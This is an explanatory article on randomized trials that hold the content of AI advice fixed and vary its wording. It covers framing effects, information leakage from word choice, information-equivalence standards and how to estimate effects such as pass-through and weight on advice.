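# Information-matched variants of AI advice in randomized trials

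## What an information-matched trial of AI advice is

An information-matched trial of AI advice is a randomized experiment in which people receive the same advice in different wordings. The researchers hold the facts and the recommendation fixed, change one feature of the delivery that they suspect sways judgment, and compare people's choices. The method comes from the psychology of decision-making, where it dates back to at least the early 1980s, but its use on chatbots is recent.

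Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to start saving, and the assistant gives one of these two replies.

> Given your income and rent, I'd put $150 a month into the savings account. It pays 4% interest, the bank collects the money on the first of each month, and you can stop whenever you like.

> Given your income and rent, I'd put $5 a day into the savings account. It pays 4% interest, the bank collects the money on the first of each month, and you can stop whenever you like.

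The two versions differ only in how they phrase the amount. The account, the interest rate, the collection date and the right to stop are word for word the same, and the two amounts are equal over a thirty-day month. People will probably still respond differently. Hershfield, Shu and Benartzi (2018) tested this contrast without AI on thousands of new users of a financial technology app. The published version of their study, *Temporal Reframing and Participation in a Savings Program*, reports that the daily wording quadrupled the number of people who signed up for a recurring deposit. Three times as many people from the highest income bracket as from the lowest joined under the monthly wording, but this gap disappeared under the daily wording.

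### The parts of the design

The two replies above are *matched variants*, versions of the same advice that the writer intends to contain the same decision-relevant information but differ in one chosen feature. That feature, called the *bias trigger*, is the unit of time in this example. In other trials it is an anchor (a number people see before making their own estimate), a default, a vivid anecdote or a confident tone.

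*Decision-relevant information* is whatever in the advice should change a careful reader's beliefs about the options, including the interest rate and the right to stop. If the daily version had left out the right to stop, fewer people might sign up because they sensibly feared a commitment they could not leave, and the researcher could no longer attribute the difference in sign-ups to the unit of time.

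In an information-matched trial, the variants of the advice must give the reader the same information. Giving the AI systems the same information does not guarantee this. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave two language models the same table of eleven pension products and asked each for a portfolio. One model returned an aggressive mix and the other a conservative one. The aggressive mix had an expected return 3.12 percentage points higher and a volatility 6.26 points higher. Although the models had identical inputs, their recommendations differed, so comparing them is a contrast in content.

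Some trials add a *neutral variant*, written to contain no bias trigger. Without one, a trial can show that two triggered versions lead to different choices, but not which version changed people's choices. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) used a neutral version to settle this for the status quo effect, the tendency to favour an option because it is the current arrangement. Under this effect, an option should be most popular when the chatbot presents it as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version, and least popular when a rival option has that label. Neutral versions are harder to write for some triggers than for others. In the savings example, a sum of money over time needs some unit, so giving both the daily and the monthly figure is perhaps as close to neutral as a reply can get.

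The last part is *random assignment*, which means that chance decides who reads which version. With enough people, the two groups then resemble each other in income, caution, arithmetic and other traits that nobody measured, so any gap too large to be luck can be attributed to the text. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison without random assignment. Students chose between a safe option and a gamble, worded either as lives saved or as lives lost, and could first open cards with further information. Decisions made after opening no card or one card differed by 19 points between the wordings, while decisions made after more cards showed no clear difference. This doesn't establish that information removes the effect of wording, because the students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been more careful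 to begin with. Each topic also appeared in only one wording, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the topic.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but whoever writes the texts has to make the texts comparable.

### Description invariance and the disease problem

The expectation that matched variants will produce the same choices rests on what Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, called invariance, the principle that a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. They treated two descriptions as the same problem if the decision-maker would, on reflection, agree that they are. That person should then choose the same way under both, even without reflecting. They considered invariance one of the most compelling assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice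 under risk, and noted that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

The best-known violation is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Respondents imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

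| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so the sure option is the same programme in both rows. The gambles also match, and each has an expected toll of 400 deaths, the same as the sure option. (Critics dispute the equivalence, because "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated.) The share choosing the sure option still fell by 50 percentage points between the rows. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

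Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 lives then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which makes the sure 200 attractive. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, which makes the gamble attractive. The word "saved" or "die" sets the reference point. But the 1981 study had no neutral variant, so it cannot show whether "saved" made people more likely to choose the sure option or "die" made them less likely to.

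Their 1986 article includes a case closer to real advice, from a study of lung cancer treatments by McNeil and colleagues. One group read how many patients out of 100 were alive after surgery and after radiation therapy, while another read how many had died. In the survival version, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version, and experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the wording than clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman noted that invariance would hold if people put every description into one standard form before choosing, for example by converting all mortality rates to survival rates. This conversion is easy, but people don't do it unprompted.

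### Choices without an answer key

A trial that scores accuracy needs a correct answer to score against. To find out whether AI advice improves diagnoses, someone must establish what the patients had. Occasionally the options themselves show which choice is better. In another problem from 1981, 73% of respondents picked a pair of gambles that was $10 worse, whatever happened, than another pair they could have chosen. When the researchers added up the sums for a further group, everyone picked the better pair. Most decisions people want advice on can't be scored this way. The results of a pension allocation take decades to appear, and even then luck obscures whether the choice was a good one.

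Comparing matched variants avoids the problem because each group's choices are the baseline for the other's. In the disease problem, the effect is 72% minus 22%, or 50 percentage points, and calculating it doesn't require deciding which programme is right. However, this difference measures how far wording moved people, and doesn't by itself identify who, if anyone, chose badly.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, built an AI trial around this feature. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discuss the ranking with an AI system and then rank the stocks again. There was no correct order, and the first rankings included all six possible orders. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six to argue for in advance, using each equally often, so on average it could not push people toward a better answer. For half the participants,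 the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as their job or household. In that half, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Judging the advice by later share prices would have taken years, and the result would have reflected the three companies more than the advice.

The absence of an answer key also affects the people taking the advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports three experiments suggesting that people learn how reliable an AI assistant is only when they get feedback on the true answers. Someone choosing a pension gets no such feedback in time to use it, which is one reason to measure how much the wording of advice alone can influence a choice.

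### Designs that leave the content free

Much research on AI advice addresses a different question and lets the content of the advice vary. The simplest design compares people who consulted an AI with people who consulted nobody. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, made this comparison with 572 participants and added a third group who talked to another person. Decision-makers split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Average donations were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a human and £30.4 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

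That result helps answer whether access to an adviser changed giving, but large differences would have been hard to interpret. The AI received a description of the lottery and an instruction to stay on topic, but no other guidance. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers. It also shared facts about the charity more often, suggested a specific amount in 63.9% of conversations (against 33.3%), and affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% (against 47%). Any of these differences could have affected donations. The null result is also hard to interpret, because facts about malaria nets might have raised donations while reassurance lowered them. Maier and colleagues call their human advisers "matched" because they worked under conditions comparable to the AI's, but the study did not require the two kinds of adviser to say the same things.

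Persuasion contests mix content and delivery more thoroughly still. In the fourth experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, human participants and language models both played the persuader, and the researchers preregistered two rival predictions, one favoring each side. The case for the models rested partly on their arguments being fluent, knowledgeable and dense with information. If the models won, their score would be the same whether they had persuaded listeners through knowledge, which may be a good reason to be persuaded, or through fluency, which is a weaker one.

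Choi and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the advice's content from that of its explanation by varying the two independently. Their 400 participants, all South Korean employees with workplace pensions, first chose a portfolio and then saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation, with or without a short paragraph explaining its logic. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. The figure was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The content clearly mattered, but any effect of the explanation was too small or too noisy to detect in a trial of this size.

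A matched trial also fixes the content and varies only the delivery. With a live chatbot, this means restricting its output. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used chatbots that supplied consistent facts while stressing either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. Rahman and colleagues wrote a six-stage script for the argument and confined the AI to figures and points from the company profiles on the screen. A second language model, which was not told which version each participant had received, then checked the transcripts. Coverage of the evidence was equivalent with and without the personal tailoring, within a margin of half a point on the rating scale.

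### Where the design can fail

An information-matched trial depends on its versions conveying the same information. Checking that they use the same facts does not fully establish this, because readers may still come away with different beliefs. The tailored replies in the stock trial drew on the same company data as the plain ones, but someone told how a stock suits a person of their age and income may have learned something about fit, which is a reasonable basis for changing a ranking. Similarly, Choi and colleagues treat the explanation in the pension trial as a change in presentation only, although a paragraph on why some products get no money could inform a reader who had not worked that out.

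A result also may not hold outside the trial, since effects vary with the scenario even in the laboratory. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* found that an option's share rose from 14% to 51% when the chatbot presented it as the status quo in a budget decision, but presenting an investment option that way had no significant effect. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, as in the disease problem, had a strong effect in a complex dialogue and only a weak one in a simple dialogue.

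AI systems in use also write their own advice and adapt it to the person asking. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to their model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average of £36.7. A trial with matched variants based on the £97 answer would have tested advice that the model rarely gave participants.

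## When two pieces of advice carry the same information

Two pieces of advice can carry "the same information" in at least four senses. In the loosest sense, they make the same claims. A stricter standard requires them to be logically equivalent. A third, stricter still, requires that a perfectly rational reader would believe the same things after reading either one. The fourth requires that the people in the trial actually believe the same things whichever one they read.

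### Four standards

The easiest check is a list. Someone writes down the facts that the advice should contain and ticks them off in each version. These two sentences would pass:

> The fund charges low fees, and it has beaten its rivals for ten years.

> The fund has beaten its rivals for ten years because it charges low fees.

Both sentences mention the fees and the track record, but the second also makes a causal claim, which matters to an investor because low fees will probably continue and luck may not. The sentences therefore share the listed claims but are not logically equivalent.

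Two sentences are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other:

> Five years after this treatment, 80% of patients are alive.

> Five years after this treatment, 20% of patients have died.

The classical theory of semantic information, examined in *Information Flow and Impossible Situations* (Sequoiah-Grayson, 2006), assigns the same information to logically equivalent sentences, so the pair matches perfectly under that theory. But a patient might wonder why the doctor brought up deaths. If doctors tend to mention deaths when a treatment is worse than usual, a rational patient should think less of a treatment described this way. In that case, the pair fails the ideal-reader standard, which requires both versions to give an ideal reader the same *posterior belief*, the probability they assign to a claim after taking in new evidence. The ideal reader is Bayesian, meaning they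 revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

A pair can also satisfy an ideal reader and still mislead real ones:

> The account pays a fixed 4% a year, compounded yearly, so leave your $1,000 in it for thirty years.

> The account pays a fixed rate, compounded yearly, that turns $1,000 into $3,243 over thirty years, so leave your $1,000 in it.

If readers know that a coin toss decided which version they got, an ideal reader works out the compound interest immediately and believes the same things either way. A real saver who reads the first version might count $40 of interest a year for thirty years, without compounding, and expect only $2,200.

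Two pieces of advice can meet one standard and fail another. Readers who skim past the word "because" may form identical beliefs from the two fund sentences, although the sentences differ in content. The standard a trial needs depends on its claim. To say that wording changed choices without changing what people believed about the options, researchers need actual readers' beliefs to match. To say that people who responded to the wording reasoned badly, they also need to show that an ideal reader would not have responded.

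### What a choice of words gives away

Two logically equivalent sentences can still give a reader different information, because the reader also learns which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie make this point in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, a 2008 chapter. They accept that anything that follows from one sentence also follows from the other, but experimenters can't give participants the bare fact of an 80% survival rate. Participants learn that a speaker *said* "80% survive", which is a different fact from a speaker having said "20% die". If speakers have reasons for preferring one phrase, listeners can infer the reason from the phrase. *Information leakage* is what a reader can validly infer from a speaker's choice of one wording over a logically equivalent one.

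The standard illustration is a half-filled cup of water. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, found that people were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. Listeners given only the phrase made the matching inference, so they guessed that a "half empty" cup had started full. McKenzie and Nelson explain that speakers tend to mention whichever attribute is above its *reference point*, which is its initial, usual or expected level. If the cup started full, its emptiness has increased, so speakers are more likely to describe it as "half empty".

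*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) followed those pencil-and-paper studies with new experiments, some of which used real water. Each participant had a full glass and an empty one. The experimenter asked them, supposedly just to get things started, to pour water from one to the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. After the pouring, both glasses held the same amount, so either would do. Participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. The pattern also held for quarters and three-quarters, and follow-up questionnaires showed that participants didn't realize what the experiment was about.

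Speakers showed the same pattern with dice. Participants rolled a die six times and then described the result. The die had either five white sides and one black side or the reverse. When each colour came up three times, 83% of participants described the outcome in terms of black if black was the rare colour on the die, compared with 36% if it was the common one.

How much a phrase reveals about the starting level depends on how often speakers use it regardless of that level. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, put the cup question to 200 Japanese respondents. When the glass had started empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it had started full, so most people preferred "half empty" in both cases. If a listener begins with even odds on how the glass started, these rates imply a 66% chance that it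 started empty after hearing "half full", and a 43% chance after hearing "half empty". The more common phrase therefore changes the listener's estimate less. Among respondents whose choice fitted the reference-point pattern, only 47% gave the starting level as their reason. In a second experiment, the starting level appeared only in a picture from an earlier task. It still affected which phrase respondents chose, but none of them mentioned it, so speakers can evidently reveal information without knowing it.

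A speaker's choice of wording can reveal their opinion as well as their reference point. Sher and McKenzie had people read about a research team that was either admired and ambitious or hopeless, then describe it to a supervisor. Both teams had the same success rate, but people were much more likely to report it as a success rate rather than a failure rate for the admired team. Positive wording can therefore work as an implicit recommendation.

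Matched variants of AI advice usually contain an explicit recommendation, so readers have less to infer about what the adviser favours. Readers may still infer how strongly the adviser favours it. In the savings example, "$5 a day" might suggest that the adviser considers the sum small for someone on that income.

### When a coin toss chooses the words

Suppose an adviser uses the survival frame for 80% of treatments that are better than usual and 40% of those that are worse, and uses the mortality frame for the rest. A patient starts out thinking that a treatment is equally likely to be better or worse. Out of 100 treatments, the adviser would then use the survival frame for 40 of the 50 better ones and 20 of the 50 worse ones. After hearing the survival frame, the patient should believe that the treatment is better than usual with probability 40/60, or 2/3. The adviser uses the mortality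 frame for the other 10 better treatments and 30 worse ones, so after hearing it the patient's probability should be 10/40, or 1/4. A rational patient's probability therefore differs by about 42 percentage points between the two frames, even though they are logically equivalent.

In a trial, a random number generator picks the frame, so "survival" appears equally often for better and worse treatments, and anyone who knew this should stay at 1/2. Participants usually don't know it, and they can reasonably treat what they see as ordinary advice. The table shows what a rational patient should believe under three assumptions about who picked the words.

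| Patient's assumption about the wording | Probability of "better than usual" after survival frame | After mortality frame |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary adviser chose it | 67% | 25% |
| Equal chances of an ordinary adviser or a coin toss | 59% | 39% |
| A coin toss chose it | 50% | 50% |

A patient in the top row may accept the treatment under one frame and refuse it under the other. The researcher would record a framing effect, although the patient made no mistake in reasoning. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the two groups' beliefs diverge only after they read the advice.

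One remedy is to state whatever readers would otherwise have to infer. If both versions give the usual survival rate, readers don't have to infer it from the frame. Sher and McKenzie describe a case where this worked. Participants judged which of two observations better supported a hypothesis, and their answers depended on which of two logically equivalent phrasings of it they had read. People tend to phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events, so the phrasing suggests which events are rare, and rare events are better evidence. The effect of phrasing virtually disappeared when the hypotheses concerned familiar topics and the researchers reminded participants which events were rare.

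What a reader should infer from an AI adviser's phrasing is less obvious. Someone who thinks a chatbot's phrasing is arbitrary should infer little from it, but someone who thinks the chatbot has picked up doctors' habits of speech should infer about as much as from a doctor. Which reader is right depends on how often a given model uses each frame for good and bad options, just as it would with a human speaker. Sher and McKenzie note in *Framing Effects* that inspection is usually enough to establish logical equivalence, but establishing information equivalence takes empirical study of how speakers choose their words.

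### Whether inference does the work

Information leakage shows that a framing effect could be rational, but people may respond to wording for other reasons. Shoppers rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two explanations. The traditional explanation is that "lean" evokes more pleasant associations. The other is that shoppers infer from "75% lean" that beef is typically less lean than that.

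Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, found a way to convey the inference people draw from a wording without using the wording itself. Their 414 students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. One group rated a player who "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots". The average rating was 4.93 out of 10 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed", an ordinary framing effect. A second group read one of the two wordings but estimated how a typical player performs instead of rating the player. Those who read "made" guessed that typical players make 42% of their shots, while those who read "missed" guessed 49%.

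Each member of a third group received one of these estimates as background information, along with a description of the player that gave both the 40% made and the 60% missed. They still rated him at 5.50 on average when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed". This gap of 1.04 points was not statistically distinguishable from the 1.51-point gap in the first group.

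The result shows that inferences about the typical player are enough to produce a framing effect. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary effect comes from such inferences, because the third group was given the estimate as a fact, while people in the first group may never have made an estimate. The scenario also called the player's performance "quite unusual", which may have encouraged people to think about what was usual. In a second experiment by Leong and colleagues, basketball experts, who already knew how players typically perform, showed a smaller framing effect, which also supports the inference account.

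### "At least 200"

The case for leakage is weaker in the disease problem, where the sure option is described as either saving 200 of 600 people or letting 400 die. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether leakage matters there. In a preliminary experiment, they gave participants a full description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Among people who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who began with even odds on the speaker's preference should then put the chance that the speaker favours the sure option at 63% after hearing "saved" and 27% after hearing "die". But participants tended to mention both survivors and deaths when describing the gamble, whereas the original problem uses a single frame for both programmes,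 so the experiment doesn't establish what information the original wording leaks.

David Mandel objects that the two versions of the disease problem may not be logically equivalent. In ordinary speech, people often use a number to mean a minimum. Someone who says they have $20 on them isn't lying if they have $25. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure option saves 200 or more in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second. The gambles don't change, because in both versions they save either everyone or no one. These readers therefore have a good reason to choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

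In an experiment that Mandel published in 2014, participants faced a similar choice involving 600 people in a war-torn region and then reported what they had taken the number to mean. The framing effect appeared among the 64% who had read it as "at least" that many, but not among those who had read it as exact. This fits the objection but isn't conclusive, because participants reported their reading only after choosing and weren't randomly assigned to a reading. Those who read the number as exact may have shown no effect because they were more careful.

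Adding the word "exactly" to the options is a better test, because researchers can assign it at random. Mandel predicted that it would eliminate the effect. On the research blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson reported that the effect persisted when they added "exactly", and concluded that it is not a linguistic artifact. Fisher (2020) argues in *Rationalising Framing Effects* that even if people do read the numbers as minimums, it is unclear whether this makes their choices rational. Minimum readings probably explain some people's answers, but they don't seem to explain the whole effect. Researchers writing matched variants can easily add "exactly" as a precaution.

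### The information equivalence condition

The term "information equivalence" has two definitions. For Sher and McKenzie, it holds when a listener *could* infer nothing relevant to their decision from which frame the speaker chose. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) defines it by what participants *do* believe. It holds when readers of different variants form the same beliefs about everything relevant except what the experimenter meant to change. A trial of AI advice needs this second definition.

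In symbols, let Z be the version that a participant reads, either 0 or 1, and let B be that participant's beliefs about the background of the scenario. The condition is

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every participant.

Each person reads only one version, so researchers cannot observe both sides of this equation for the same person. They can compare the two groups' average background beliefs, which should be equal if the condition holds. Equal averages do not prove that it holds, because one version could raise some people's beliefs and lower others'.

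Dafoe and colleagues' main example is an experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and described it as either a democracy or not. Participants knew that democracies differ from other countries in many ways, so the description also changed their beliefs about more than the country's government. Those who read "democracy" were more likely to think that the country was rich, majority white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Beliefs about all ten background features that the researchers asked about differed between the groups. Any difference in support for an attack could therefore partly reflect these other beliefs.

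Asking participants to think of the country in the abstract didn't help. Adding details on trade and alliances narrowed the gaps for those features and closely related ones, but not for the others. The most effective fix was a story in which chance determined the type of government. An assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and the country stayed democratic. Participants who saw the type of government as a result of chance had less reason to draw conclusions from it about religion or oil.

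Participants can draw different conclusions from two outcomes even when told that a lottery decided between them. In a study of childcare and promotions, participants read that a firm allocated free childcare places by lottery, and then that they had won or lost. Winners and losers still held different beliefs about the firm, though the difference was smaller than without the lottery. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that winners may have assumed there were many places and losers that there were few. Participants in an advice trial might likewise infer different things from two wordings, even if told that a coin toss picked the one they saw.

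A violation doesn't necessarily overturn a result. In the democracy experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy under every design. The estimated effect was slightly larger in the assassination version, where background beliefs were best balanced. Still, only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

The condition is stricter for matched variants of advice. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to change only one belief, about the type of government, whereas rewriting "$150 a month" as "$5 a day" is usually meant to change no beliefs about the account. Confident wording is a difficult case because readers may reasonably treat an adviser's confidence as evidence.

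### Formal measures of information

The statistician David Blackwell developed a theory around 1950 that makes the ideal-reader standard precise. It compares *signals*. A signal is an adviser's whole rule for what to say in each state of the world, such as "always report the survival rate". One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise or discarding detail, without looking at the world again. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every rational decision-maker, whatever their goals, would do at least as well with the first signal as with the second.

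An adviser who always reports survival rates and one who always reports mortality rates are equally informative, because subtracting either rate from 100% gives the other. An adviser who picks the frame according to how the treatment compares with the usual one is more informative than both, as long as patients don't already know what is usual. Converting all of this adviser's reports into survival rates would discard the clue in the choice of frame. That clue can be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the adviser uses the survival frame for 80% of better treatments and 40% of worse ones, the frame carries about 0.12 bits about whether a treatment is better or worse, compared with none if a coin toss picks the frame.

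These calculations require knowing the adviser's rule, or at least what readers believe the rule to be. Readers of AI advice often have no idea what the rule is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where "DGP" stands for data-generating process, the rule that produces the messages. Their 377 participants looked at photographs of faces, estimated the probability that each person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and revised their estimate. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people don't know the rule, there is no single correct Bayesian answer without further assumptions about what they believe the rule is. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a pair of variants meets the ideal-reader standard because they assume different rules.

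The participants didn't behave much like ideal readers either. A generalized version of Bayes' rule that allows for common errors predicts relatively small changes in belief when someone is already almost certain, but participants revised most when the AI contradicted a belief they were almost certain of. Two non-Bayesian models fitted the average revisions better, including among participants who had received details of the AI's accuracy.

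*Usable information*, a newer measure that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, drops the assumption that readers can work out everything a text implies. It measures how much a text improves prediction for a particular family of readers. This is the difference, in bits, between how well the best predictor in the family does with the text and how well the best one does without it. If the family includes every possible predictor, the measure is the same as the classical one. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) explains the idea with a translation example. Encrypting an English sentence leaves its information about the French translation unchanged in the classical sense, but a translator who can't decrypt it can no longer use that information. For the two descriptions of the savings account, this measure could show that many readers can use "$3,243" more easily than "4% a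 year, compounded yearly".

Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure to product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. After the release of ChatGPT, listings contained 0.143 bits more information that a language model could use to predict whether an AI agent would select the product. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information that people could use. Two texts may therefore carry the same usable information for one kind of reader but not for another.

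Usable information still measures only an amount, not the direction of an effect. Two versions of a text could be equally useful for predicting a decision even if one makes people more likely to accept an option and the other makes them less likely to, so equal scores don't show that readers formed the same beliefs. The measure also requires a model of the reader. For human readers, Frey and Ethayarajh suggest surveying people or using a learned model of their behaviour. A researcher who surveys readers anyway can use a belief check, which asks them directly what they took the advice to mean.

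## How the trial is designed and the effect estimated

A matched trial needs a decision on which people disagree. If 95% of participants would pick the same pension fund whatever they read, the wording of the advice can change very few choices. A roughly even split lets the wording shift choices in either direction, and a small pilot without advice shows whether people are split that way. It also helps if participants face the decision in their own lives and something depends on their answer. Choi and colleagues recruited only employees who bear the investment risk of their workplace pension, and paid a bonus based on how each chosen portfolio performed in a simulation.

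### The arms

Suppose an AI compares two savings accounts, A and B, and the bias trigger is a tick the app has already placed next to one of them. A full design has four arms, shown here with invented results.

| Arm | What participants see | Choose account A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger toward A | The comparison, with A ticked | 62% |
| Trigger toward B | The comparison, with B ticked | 48% |
| Neutral | The comparison, with nothing ticked | 56% |
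| No advice | Only the terms of each account | 50% |

Moving the tick from B to A raises A's share by 14 points. Compared with the neutral arm, ticking A adds 6 points and ticking B removes 8. A's share is also 6 points higher in the neutral arm than in the no-advice arm, which is the effect of the comparison itself. A researcher with little money might keep only the two trigger arms, because the gap between opposed triggers is usually the largest and so needs the fewest participants to detect.

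The no-advice arm should differ from the others only in the advice. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants with an adviser stated a non-binding preference before the conversation, while the control group went straight to a final decision. The groups therefore differed in both the advice and the earlier answer, and people who have already named a figure may stick to it. A better control group would also answer twice, with no advice in between, which would show how often people change their minds unprompted. Choi and colleagues found that 81% of participants revised their portfolio after seeing the recommendation, but the study had no such control group, and some participants might have revised anyway.

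### One version or both

Each participant reads one version in a *between-person* design and both versions in a *within-person* design. The within-person design requires fewer people because each person's two answers are compared with each other. But someone who reads "$150 a month" and then "$5 a day" may notice that the amounts match and make their second answer consistent with their first.

A good compromise is to give each participant several different decisions and have the computer randomly draw one version of the advice separately for each. Nobody sees the same advice twice, but earlier decisions can still affect later ones, so the order of the decisions should also be random.

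### The effect as a difference in potential outcomes

Let Yᵢ(a) be 1 if person i would choose account A after reading the version with A ticked, and 0 if not. Let Yᵢ(b) be the same for the version with B ticked. These are *potential outcomes*, the choices the person would make under each version. The effect on that person is

Yᵢ(a) − Yᵢ(b),

which nobody can observe, because the person reads only one version. The average over everyone is

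τ = E[Yᵢ(a) − Yᵢ(b)] = E[Yᵢ(a)] − E[Yᵢ(b)].

Because assignment is random, the share choosing A in each arm estimates one of the two terms on the right, and the difference between the shares estimates this average. In the example, τ is 62% − 48%, or 14 points. An *estimand* is the quantity a trial is designed to estimate. The effect of the trigger toward A relative to the neutral version would be a different estimand, with a different value.

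A *switcher* is a person who would choose differently depending on the version. The average effect, τ, is the percentage of people who would switch to follow the tick minus the percentage who would switch against it. It is 14 points if 14% would follow the tick and nobody would react against it, and also if 20% would follow it and 6% would react against it. A trigger could therefore change many choices and still have an average effect of zero.

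### Weight on advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often use *weight on advice*, which measures how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advised value:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advised − first)

Suppose someone plans to save $100 a month, the AI advises $150, and the person settles on $120. The person moved $20 of the $50 toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 20/50, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. If the average weight is 0.4 under confident wording and 0.25 under hedged wording, the confident wording raised it by 0.15.

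The formula gives undefined or extreme weights when the first estimate equals or is close to the advice. A person who starts at $150 has no weight, because the denominator is zero. A person who starts at $148 and ends at $160 has a weight of 6, which could distort the average of a small group. Researchers can cap the values or drop people who started within a fixed distance of the advice. Dropping them doesn't bias the comparison between matched versions, because the first estimate comes before the advice and the advised value is the same in both arms. But the result then describes only people who initially disagreed with the AI by more than that distance. The formula also assumes that the advised value is what influences people's estimates. An anchor is a separate number with its own influence, which researchers measure with an anchoring index instead.

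Choice shares work better when the options don't lie on a scale, as with surgery and radiation. They also don't require a first answer, so participants have no earlier answer to stick to. A related measure of AI use, from *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), is the percentage of rounds in which a participant changed their answer to match the AI's recommendation. This is easy to count, but a participant who already agreed with the AI can't switch to its answer, so more initial agreement lowers the score.

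### Crossing content with presentation

A change in presentation can push everyone toward one option whatever the advice, or it can make people follow the advice more closely. A trial with a single recommendation can't distinguish these effects. If people take more risk when an aggressive recommendation comes with an explanation than when it doesn't, the explanation may have made them bolder or more likely to follow the advice. Adding a conservative recommendation distinguishes the two. If explanations make people bolder, they should increase risk-taking under both recommendations, but if they make people follow the advice more closely, they should increase it under the aggressive recommendation and reduce it under the conservative one.

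The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues uses this crossed structure. For both the aggressive and the conservative portfolio, 100 employees aged 35 to 55 received the recommendation with a written rationale, and another 100 received it without one. The researchers produced the recommendations by giving each model the same prompt 100 times and using its most frequent portfolio. The aggressive portfolio put 60% of the money into products graded high or very high risk, compared with 20% for the conservative one. Participants saw their own first portfolio next to the AI's before entering a final one.

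Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations. Writing r_A for the aggressive recommendation, r_C for the conservative one and p for a participant's portfolio, each as a list of eleven percentages, the position is

a(p) = (r_A − r_C) · (p − r_C) / ‖r_A − r_C‖²

This puts the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The *pass-through* is the difference in average final position between people who received the aggressive recommendation and people who received the conservative one. It is the share of the difference in advice that is reflected in people's choices. Adjusted for first portfolios, the pass-through is 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 43%.

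The rationale did not make people bolder or more cautious overall, since it shifted the average position by only −0.015. Its effect on obedience is less clear. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of about −4 to +22 percentage points for the change in pass-through, so the rationale may have had no effect or may have increased pass-through by as much as two thirds.

They also extended weight on advice to eleven products by counting only the part of each revision that pointed toward the recommendation:

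weight on advice = (final − first) · (advised − first) / ‖advised − first‖²
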